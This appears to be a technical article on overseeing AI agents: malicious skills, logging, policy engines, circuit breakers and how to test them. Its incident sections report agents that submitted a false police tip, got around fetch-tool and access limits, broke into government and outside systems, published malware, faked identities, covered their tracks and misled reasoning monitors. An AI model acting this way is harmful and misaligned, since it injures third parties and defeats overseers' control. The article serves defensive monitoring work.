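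Most automatic warnings are not confirmed on review. Zhao and colleagues confirmed 25% of the skills their own scanner flagged, and Liu and colleagues confirmed 3.7%. *After the Party* (2026) found that three security scanners disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 ClawHub skills they all covered. A scanner's warning about a skill may therefore be no more than a reason to read its files.

Scanners also miss malicious skills. *MalSkills* (2026) confirmed 400 in seven registries, including 262 in three registries that already had security checks.

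The average rate is a poor guide to any one skill, because a few accounts publish most of the malicious ones. Two publishers were responsible for 88% of Zhao and colleagues' cases. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a campaign in which twelve accounts published at least 1,184 malicious skills. Copies also inflate some counts. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills but counted the same skill again when someone republished it under a new name.

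Skills that merely do too much are more common. Wu and colleagues found that 6,590 of 68,312 skills (9.6%) included actions beyond what the user's task allowed or needed. Some of these skills may be hostile, but careless instructions can also lead to such actions.

The signal a malicious skill raises depends on how it works. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalSkillBench*, collected 703 malicious skills from public sources, and 86.3% used a fake prerequisite, a harmful program that the agent must supposedly install first. Undocumented behaviour was also common. Liu and colleagues found it in 115 of their 157 malicious skills, most often as connections to undocumented addresses. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) describes a skill that sends every matching request through the attacker's server. The table gives the signals to expect from each method, deduced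 from how the skills work:

| What the skill does | Denials | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the agent to install a harmful program | Up if the policy restricts downloads or commands | Up if the skill won't run without the program |
| Reads passwords or keys and sends them away | Up if the policy checks files or destinations | Usually normal |
| Does its job, then uploads the user's file | Up if the policy checks destinations | Normal |
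| Sends requests through an attacker's server | Normal if the operator has approved that server | Normal |

Failures are a poor sign of malice because an attacker wants the skill to work well enough that people keep it. Permission denials are more useful, but only if the permission rules are narrow, because a skill that runs with all of its user's privileges can steal a key without being denied.

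## Misbehaviour that raises neither denials nor failures

An agent can do harm without causing a single denial or failed call. If the rules allow a harmful action, the policy engine logs an approval, and if the skill then carries it out, the circuit breaker counts a success. Both records are correct, because the fault is in what the agent asked for. In a silent failure, the call also looks like a success, but the skill itself has gone wrong.

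Several incidents from 2026 fit this description at least partly. All happened in companies' or institutes' own testing and research, not in products that customers use. The public accounts rarely show whether each action had a permission check or each skill had a circuit breaker, so what these controls would have recorded is inferred from what the agents did.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

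On 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a website that collects tips about unsolved murders in Philadelphia. It claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page, but the page didn't describe a suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The model's job was to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out, and Anthropic thinks it was producing example content rather than trying to deceive anyone.

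The model's instructions barred it from logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, giving personal data or making destructive submissions. But The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic as saying that they "did not rule out form submissions". A policy engine that enforced exactly these instructions would probably have approved the tip, because the form needed no account and the model left the optional name and contact fields blank. A person might call a false tip in a murder case destructive, but a written rule could hardly settle that. The form also worked, so a circuit breaker would have recorded a success.

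The tip went to spam and never reached investigators, and officials haven't explained why. Anthropic and the police both had a record of it all along, but Anthropic didn't find it until 28 September, after 72 days, and told the police on 7 October. The police hadn't known about the tip but then found it in the website's records, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website*.

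Anthropic stopped the automated process behind the tip only when it discovered what had happened, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. If the process had been running since July, it had ten weeks to submit other forms.

### Workarounds on ordinary websites

The tip is one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, accessed data that required a token or fee, or got around limits in its own web-fetching tool. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. It withholds most of the organisations' names and some details, so outsiders can't easily check that claim.

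In one case, a local government's property map sent working access tokens to every visitor's browser. Claude Mythos 5 used them to query the map's server directly for data that normally costs money. Because the tokens were valid, the server would not have refused the requests, and the operator's log would probably show them as approved requests to a public map.

Several models used free URL shorteners to get around a URL length limit in some of Anthropic's fetch tools. The limit is meant to block unwanted actions such as injection attacks, in which a request carries hidden commands. A check that looks only at the requested address would approve the shortened URL, because it is short and valid. The policy engine can catch this by following the redirect and applying its rules to the final address.

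Instructions alone don't always prevent such actions. In another evaluation, Haiku 4.5 was supposed to stop before submitting a form, but it submitted the form several times because it predicted that one more confirmation page would follow. Software could have blocked the submission regardless of that prediction.

Anthropic calls most of these behaviours "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. This is useful to an operator because a run may contain an obstacle shortly before the harmful action, even if that action succeeds. The Philadelphia run apparently had no such obstacle.

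### The Medicare statistics portal

In June, OpenAI asked an internal agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, according to a timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a public portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's health insurance programme. It found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It then read parts of the server's program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

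TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that the agent was at first refused some of the information it requested because it lacked access. But the refusals came from the websites, so they wouldn't count as denials in OpenAI's own audit log, if it had one. A web-fetching skill might also treat "access refused" as an ordinary reply from a working website rather than a failure. The operator's log would then contain the approved requests to government websites that the task called for.

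Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said an investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review covering billions of agent runs. It told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing a public address for reporting security problems.

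Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, saw the email about 36 hours later. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. Better detection could have shortened the 54 days before 12 August, but not the next 29 days, when OpenAI knew about the incident and hadn't told the agency.

### Evaluations that should have been offline

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic began reviewing its own cybersecurity tests two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review of 141,006 runs found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems.

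In each test, Claude had to retrieve secret information from another machine. According to the prompt, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. The prompt also set no limits on where to look. Because the task was to break into computers, a permission check based on the type of action would have allowed the attacks. A check could have stopped them only by comparing the target with a list of machines in the exercise.

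The earliest of the three incidents happened in April, yet Anthropic identified all three within a day of starting the review. The two organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. The registry's automated security removed it after about an hour, but by then 15 systems had run it. Neither Anthropic nor its testing partner knew of the configuration mistake until July, so the removal evidently hadn't alerted them to it.

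The review also missed a batch of transcripts. Anthropic had used an AI agent to search for the affected runs, but in August, while collecting material for METR, Anthropic found other runs that had also had internet access. One, from January, contained a fourth incident. According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a flaw in the test prevented it from stopping. It broke into an outside system instead and continued until it had used up its computing budget.

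A breaker might have opened on the failed connections to the original target, but that wouldn't have ended the run. A working way for the agent to give up would probably have been more useful.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software first looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

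The four incidents involved seven runs, or about one transcript in 69 million. A random sample of a million transcripts would have had a 1.4% chance of including any of them. A search for something this rare has to start from a feature that the harmful runs share. Internet access was a good feature to search for in tests that should have been offline, but it wouldn't distinguish the Philadelphia run from any other run that was meant to browse the web.

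The agent's explanations can also mislead a reviewer. In July, Anthropic said that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation. In September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims based only on Claude's stated beliefs. In Anthropic's tests, new monitors that read the model's reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Operators should therefore check the agent's actions and network records before reading its explanations.

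### The AI Security Institute's test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed its incident much sooner, in which an agent being tested tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and edited its earlier activity when challenged. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the model developers' filters against cyber misuse. It hadn't told the agents to leave outside people and organisations alone.

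In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions beyond the scope of the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Besides the malicious code, the actions included creating false identities and sending harmful files to real people. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring raised an alert about data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour they had stopped every run and isolated the machines.

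However, the hour is measured from the alert, and the agents' activity had begun on 25 July. The alert also depended on the agent using Tor, which it did to get around some of GitHub's network restrictions. If it had sent the same messages over an ordinary connection, the alert might have come later or not at all. AISI says that general security monitoring caught the traffic after the fact, and that monitoring designed for the evaluation could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

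Some of the behaviour would have been hard to spot by reading one run at a time. An agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had created. Each later run could look like an agent reading a public page and logging in. To find the connection, the operator would have to compare accounts and destinations across runs.

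### How long discovery took

| Incident | When it happened | When the operator found it | Time to discovery | When it told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's fourth test incident | January | August | 6 to 8 months | By 9 September |
| Anthropic's other three test incidents | From April | 24 July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest | 27 July |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | Up to 54 days | 10 September |
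| Philadelphia tip | 18 July | 28 September | 72 days | 7 October |
| AISI's test | 25 to 28 July | 28 July | Up to 3 days | Before AISI published its report |

AISI was the only operator to find its incident through an alert while the agents were still running. The Anthropic test incidents and the Medicare intrusion were found in later reviews. The difference between finding an incident in days and finding it in months is large enough to take seriously, but five rows can't establish that alerts work better, especially as the table omits incidents that nobody has found.

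### Does logging come too late?

Critics of relying on logs can point out that in every one of these cases the log was recorded during the harm but read only after the agent had sent the tip or read the files. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* adds that companies have a legal duty to report incidents only once they know about them, and that Anthropic's search shows how expensive it is to find out. A company that never searches its logs might therefore never have to report an incident.

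The objection is right that a log doesn't prevent the first harmful action, but a log can limit how often the action is repeated. If Anthropic had run a daily query for submitted forms, it could have stopped the process behind the Philadelphia tip after one day instead of 72.

Records also let operators search later for problems that nobody had thought of at the time. Anthropic found three incidents within a day of starting to look, which suggests that most of the delay came from not looking. It started because another company had disclosed an incident, so operators would do better to schedule searches than to wait for such news.

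Notification also depends on records. The Philadelphia police could find the tip once they knew about it, and AISI worked with GitHub to notify the users its agents had contacted. Services Australia searched its own logs to check whether the agent had done anything that OpenAI's email left out. Without records on both sides, the agency would have had to rely on OpenAI's account.

Finally, a recorded case can lead to a new rule. Anthropic had already cut off live internet access for some high-risk and cybersecurity evaluations. After the cases in its October report, it extended the restriction to all internal evaluations until it can confirm that its security and monitoring reliably catch such behaviour. These benefits justify keeping the log, but for payments, messages and intrusions into other people's systems, the operator also needs a safeguard that acts before or during the harm.

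### Signals that would have helped

The simplest protection in the Philadelphia case would have been a rule about which kinds of action are allowed. AlexClaw's `:web_read` covers both reading a page and sending something to it, but these should need separate permissions. The policy engine could then refuse all submissions except to listed sites. This would cause some false denials, because many websites use forms for searches. It might also have missed the Medicare intrusion, in which the agent sent its instructions through an interface meant for ordinary queries. In AISI's test, the agents needed the internet only to download tools, so a short list of download sites might have been enough.

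Network monitoring works best when the operator knows what normal traffic looks like. An offline test should have no outside connections, so a single one is worth an alert. Suppose the operator has a table of runs, with a field for whether each may use the internet, and a table of connections recorded by a firewall that the agent can't control:

```sql
SELECT r.run_id, min(c.time) AS first_connection
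FROM runs r
JOIN connections c ON c.run_id = r.run_id
WHERE r.internet_allowed = false
  AND c.is_external = true
GROUP BY r.run_id;
```

The innocent explanation is usually background traffic, such as a machine checking for software updates, which the operator can block or exclude. This query would probably have found all four of Anthropic's test incidents on the day each happened, if the firewall recorded the connections. Anthropic says real-time monitoring of the evaluation logs would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Network monitoring would have helped little in the Philadelphia case, because the task was to visit unfamiliar websites.

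Checks on effects can fill part of that gap. Software that catches silent failures by checking whether an action had its intended effect could also check whether the agent changed anything the task didn't require. A research task should leave other people's systems as they were, so a submission receipt, a new account or a file created on an outside server should raise an alert. The operator usually can't inspect those systems but can examine what the agent sent and what came back. The alert would come after the change, though probably on the same day.

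Refusals from outside websites are also worth recording. If a site refuses a request and the agent then gets data from the same site by another route, someone should read the transcript. Often the agent will only have found the correct public address. In the Medicare case, this signal might have led a reviewer to the intrusion, but only if they had also checked the contents of the later requests.

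Anthropic now also uses a classifier that watches for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the classifier blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Search Engine Journal reports that Anthropic's newer measures blocked every case from the October report when the company tested them. Anthropic already knew about those cases, so the result is weaker evidence that the measures will catch unfamiliar ones.

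## Testing both controls before relying on them

An operator can test both controls by deliberately causing the events they should record or stop. Testing starts with the log, because the operator needs it to judge later results. It is safest to run the tests first on a copy of the system with stand-ins for real services, then repeat a few on the live system with test accounts.

| Test | Pass condition |
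|---|---|
| Completeness | Every known action produces exactly one decision record |
| Effects | Changes counted at the target system match the log |
| Refusal | A refused action has no effect by any supported route, and the same action goes through when approved |
| Tampering | Software reports every record that the tester alters or removes |
| Injected faults | The right breaker opens within the computed number of calls |
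| Healthy traffic | Every breaker stays closed |
| Recovery | Trial calls return a repaired skill to use and keep a broken one out |
| Response | A person receives the alert and contains the problem in the agreed time |

### One record for every known action

To test whether the log is complete, a script sends 1,000 actions with known call identifiers through the agent's software, and the tester checks the log for each identifier. If the system loses a share p of its records at random, the chance that all 1,000 arrive is (1 − p)^1000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. If no record is missing, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the loss rate is below about 0.3%. For a test of another size with no missing records, dividing 3 by the number of actions gives the approximate upper limit.

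A loss rate of 0.3% would still be serious for the organisation that makes 500,000 permission checks a day, because it could lose 1,500 records daily. Lowering the bound to five records a day would take 300,000 test actions, which a script can run if the skills are stand-ins. If any record is missing, the tester should find out why before calculating anything.

The calculation assumes that real actions lose their records as often as the test actions do. But a whole route may go unlogged, as AlexClaw's core skills might, and a test that never uses that route will miss the gap. Spreading the 1,000 actions over 20 skills covers more routes, but each skill then gets only 50 actions, which bounds its loss rate at about 6%. The result also doesn't cover heavier traffic, a full disk or later software updates.

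The test actions should include badly formed requests, because tests that use only well-formed ones can miss gaps in the log. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the records of several coding agents with a separate log kept outside them. One agent, SWE-agent, accepts only one tool call at a time. When the model sent several at once, or a call with an invalid argument, SWE-agent refused the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the refusal. This affected 19 of 28 runs in one set.

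### Effects at the target system

Next, the tester counts what actually happened at the target, such as payments in the payment service or emails at the mail gateway. The comparison has to run in both directions, because one direction finds log entries without an effect and the other finds effects without a log entry. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, defines several of the possible mismatches:

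| In the operator's records | At the target | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and completed | One effect | Match |
| Approved and completed | No effect | Lost effect |
| Approved, no outcome | One effect | Orphaned effect, perhaps after a crash |
| One approved call | Two or more effects | Duplicate effect, perhaps after a retry |
| Denied | An effect | The refusal didn't work |
| Nothing | An effect | An unlogged route, or someone else using the account |

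The last case can be hard to resolve. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives an invented example in which a signed log lists three emails and passes every check, but the mail gateway recorded four. A person might have sent the fourth from the same account. Giving the agent its own account removes that doubt.

The tester should also crash the software just after an action takes effect. Xu did this in a test system that counted effects in the target's own database. Across 200 trials with crashes or repeated deliveries, simpler configurations repeated the action in 117, while the full configuration never did. Xu then switched off the step in which the software checks the target after a crash. This caused no duplicates, but in all 100 trials with a crash after the effect, the software couldn't determine whether the action had happened, a fault that a tester counting only duplicates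 would have missed. The trials reused 24 constructed cases on one person's software, so they show that the fault can occur but not how common it is.

### Refused and approved actions

To test refusals, the tester picks a forbidden action and tries it directly, inside a workflow, through another skill, after a restart and with an old approval. AlexClaw's rule against calling the Telegram skill would fail this test inside a workflow. The tester then approves the same action and checks that it goes through, because a system that blocks everything would pass a test of refusals alone.

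Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, tested approval and rejection in pairs. Both runs in a pair started with the same business data and the same proposed action, and differed only in the person's decision. The researchers separately recorded the decision, the calls the model wrote, the calls the software sent out, and the changes in the business data. They didn't rely on the agent's final message or on another model's judgement.

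The first point where these records diverge shows where to look for the fault. If a person approved an action but the model never wrote the call, the problem is in the model layer. If the model wrote the call but the harness, the software that runs the model's calls, never sent it, the problem is in the harness. If the action happened after a rejection, the workflow probably did not enforce the rejection.

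| Layer | Test | Approved actions left undone | Rejected actions carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 100 retail cases with each of three models | 7 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Harness | CrewAI, an agent framework, resuming after a pause | 336 of 672 | 0 of 672 |
| Workflow | 59 public workflows for n8n, an automation platform | Not measured | 4 of 59 |

Not all seven unfinished approvals in the model layer were mistakes. In one, the model found a price difference and reasonably asked for confirmation. In another, it cancelled the first of two orders and then asked again about the second, which the customer had already approved. In a larger set of 3,300 approvals, 68 (2.1%) were unfinished.

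In the harness layer, CrewAI kept the approval but no longer treated the approved step as pending. After a repair to its scheduling code, it completed all 672 actions. When a person approved two cancellations in one reply, Google's Agent Development Kit carried out only one of them, in all three tasks with every model. It carried out both when the approvals arrived separately.

A third framework, Agno, acted on approvals that no longer applied. A person approved a transfer on condition that a certain reserve stayed in the account, and another payment then used up part of the reserve. Agno made the transfer anyway in all four cases.

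The workflow failures are the most worrying because somebody had pressed Reject. Three of the four workflows never checked the decision. The fourth followed its rejection branch but wrote the status "Approved". All four contained an approval step, so a reviewer who confirmed only that the step existed would have passed them.

These figures are poor estimates of how often approvals fail in ordinary use. Deng, Lu and colleagues chose risky cases, and the 672 CrewAI approvals came from only 42 proposed actions. They included an n8n workflow only if approval worked, so they have no count of undone approvals for n8n. But the study shows why the tester has to look at the target system, because in each of these failures the log could contain exactly the decision that the person made.

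### What a small test can show

*AgentWall* (Aravind, 2026) reports a much smaller test of a policy engine for agents on a developer's own computer. The engine made the expected decision in 13 of 14 cases. The exception was `rm -rf /tmp/test`, which deletes a temporary folder and should have triggered a prompt to the user. The engine denied it instead, because a rule against `rm -rf /`, which would try to delete everything on the machine, ran first and matched any command that began with those characters.

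Here the overlap only blocked a command that a person might have approved. If an overly broad allow rule had been checked first, a dangerous command could have run without a prompt. Testers should therefore include requests that match two rules with different decisions.

Aravind chose the 14 cases to test his own tool, so they weren't a random sample of real requests. Even if they had been, 13 correct decisions would be compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 69% to 99%. His script also sent the requests straight to AgentWall, so the test can't show whether an agent could bypass it.

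Aravind also reports that the log captured all 50 decisions recorded during the session. Apparently 35 of them came from a single rate-limit test that repeated one kind of call. More importantly, he gives no separate count of the decisions, so any that AgentWall failed to record would be missing from both the log and the total. Even with an independent count, 50 out of 50 would only put an upper bound of about 6% on the loss rate.

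### Altered, missing and unwritable records

The tester should edit one stored record, delete another from the middle of the log and delete the last one. A hash chain with its latest hash saved elsewhere should expose all three changes. Xu's system detected all 89 confirmed alterations and raised no false alarms in 1,000 clean trials.

A second test makes the software omit or invent a record as it writes. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to aider, another coding agent, then made aider leave out a reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs, but comparing the records with the outside log exposed every omission and invention. In a later test, with the comparison rules fixed in advance, the same method found 64 of 66 alterations and wrongly flagged none of 84 clean records.

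Asking a person to read the log is a poor substitute for this comparison. Dai and colleagues' volunteers, judging by majority vote, correctly flagged 37% of altered records and wrongly flagged 10% of clean ones.

The tester also needs to make the log unwritable and check that the agent does what the operator decided it should, such as stopping payments but continuing harmless reads. When Xu injected errors into evidence writes, 75 of 100 actions were left unresolved because the software didn't mark them complete without a record. Somebody has to settle such cases by hand, so the test should include settling a few.

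### Faults that should open a breaker

Random faults make a breaker hard to test. Under the rule of 6 failures in the last 20 calls, a skill that fails 30% of the time trips the breaker after 22 calls on average. But in 42% of tests, a correct breaker that starts with no recorded calls will not have tripped after 20 calls, so a slow trip is weak evidence that the breaker is faulty.

A tester can check the breaker with a stand-in skill that fails on chosen calls, so the correct result is known in advance. If the skill fails on calls 1, 5, 9, 13, 17 and 20 and succeeds on the others, the breaker must open immediately after call 20. If the last failure comes on call 21 instead, the first failure has dropped out of the 20-call window and the breaker must stay closed. If every call fails, the breaker should open after exactly 6 calls. Every other skill's breaker should stay closed throughout these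 tests. The stand-in skill's breaker should also stay closed when the tester sends a run of bad arguments, cancellations or denied requests.

The faults should also vary in kind. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* bases its mix of faults on failure reports from 1,774 open-source projects. Explicit errors make up 71.2% of the mix, wrong or malformed content 19.1%, and delays or missing replies 9.7%. A tester who injects only error codes would leave out more than a quarter of these faults. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) tests plausible but wrong results separately from detectable faults. It makes sense to do the same here, because a breaker can respond to a wrong result only if an output check has reported it.

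The tests should include some faults that clear on a retry and others that persist. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, a temporary fault such as a locked database clears on half of all retries, while a refused permission never clears. Testing with both kinds will show whether the breaker counts retries as the operator intended.

The tester must then confirm that the faults happened. In the study based on open-source failure reports, no fault occurred in 55 of the 450 runs meant to have them, in some cases because the agent never called a tool. Xu had to repeat one group of trials because the original records didn't show whether the fault had occurred. The software that injects faults should therefore log each one. The tester should also do a run in which that software passes every call through unchanged, to check that it isn't causing failures itself.

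### Healthy traffic

Showing that a breaker rarely trips by mistake takes far more calls. At the normal failure rate of 3.6%, the 6-in-20 rule should cause one false trip in about 75,000 calls. Confirming a rate that low with 95% confidence would take 225,000 calls without a trip, or more than six years for a skill with 100 calls a day.

Replaying recorded outcomes through the breaker's code takes only seconds. The tester should use real records in their original order, which preserves any clusters of failures. If there are too few records, the tester can add simulated ones, but the result then depends on how well the simulation reproduces the clusters.

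A shorter live test with full logging on is still useful. Xu's full configuration handled about one-seventh as many actions per second as the version without safeguards. On Windows, the slowest 5% of its actions took at least 1.3 seconds longer than the slowest 5% without safeguards. With a short time limit, that delay alone could make healthy calls time out and open a breaker.

### Restoring service

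To test recovery, the tester repairs the stand-in, waits for the cooldown to end and checks that ten successful trial calls close the breaker. Next, the stand-in fails two trial calls, and the breaker must reopen with a longer cooldown. A skill that a policy rule has switched off must stay off throughout.

The tester should also make the stand-in alternate between working and failing. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* describes a cooldown that keeps an unstable tool from going in and out of service. It also describes returning traffic to normal gradually, over several successful calls. A breaker that restores all traffic at once may overload a service that has just recovered.

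Users may still be without service after the breaker closes. CrewAI's lost approvals show that software can save a decision but lose the task it applied to. The tester should open the breaker to pause several tasks, then check that each one either finishes exactly once or is reported as abandoned.

### An alert that reaches someone

The last test is a drill in which the operator triggers a realistic but harmless alert without warning the person on duty. To pass, that person has to identify the right skill, block it and cancel its queued actions within the agreed time. The drill tests the response as well as delivery because a delivered message can go unseen. OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal reached the agency's public address, but staff didn't see it for about 36 hours.

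At least one drill should happen at night and another when the first person on the list is unavailable. The alert also needs a route that the fault can't block. AlexClaw sends its breaker notices through Telegram, for example, so a network failure that opens several breakers could also stop the owner from hearing about them.

The operator should repeat the relevant tests whenever the model, a skill, the policy or the logging software changes. A few tests that take little time or compute can run every day.

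### Measures to watch in operation

Five measures are worth following once the system is in use. Each can improve while oversight stays the same or gets worse:

| Measure | How it can look good | What to check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of actions logged | Records contain almost no detail, or the total comes from the log itself | Counts at the target, and the share of required fields present |
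| Time to detect | Nobody looks for old or difficult problems | Share of planted problems found |
| Time to contain | The clock starts at the alert and stops before the harm does | Time from the first harmful action to the last |
| False trips per week | The threshold is so high that breakers hardly ever open | Calls needed to catch an injected fault |
| Share of alerts that proved real | Only the most obvious problems raise an alert | Planted problems that raised no alert |

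*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the share of relevant actions that appear in the log from the share of required fields that each record contains. If the log shows that an agent queried a database but omits the text of the query, the action counts as logged, but nobody can tell from the record what the agent read. An operator who measures only the first share could report 100% even if the records are useless in an investigation.

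Time to detect covers only the problems that somebody found. Suppose an operator finds four incidents, each after two hours, for an average of two hours. The operator then searches the old logs for the first time and finds an incident from 180 days ago. The average rises to 36 days, although oversight has improved. Reporting the results of scheduled searches separately would keep those searches from making the team's average worse.

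Time to contain depends on when the clock starts and stops. The AI Security Institute's one-hour figure, for example, leaves out the three days before the alert. The time is also shorter if the operator counts only until the agent stops, even if queued actions or stolen keys can still do harm.

Sending fewer alerts can raise the share that are real while missing more problems. If 10 of 40 weekly alerts are real, the share is 25%. A stricter rule might send only 4 alerts, all real, which would raise the share to 100% but miss six real problems a week. Judging a rule only by how many problems it catches is also misleading, because a rule that sends an alert for every call would catch them all.

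Planting known problems each month makes these figures harder to game, provided the people who tune the alerts don't know which problems were planted. If ten planted problems raise only six alerts, the operator has four failures to investigate, however good the other figures look.
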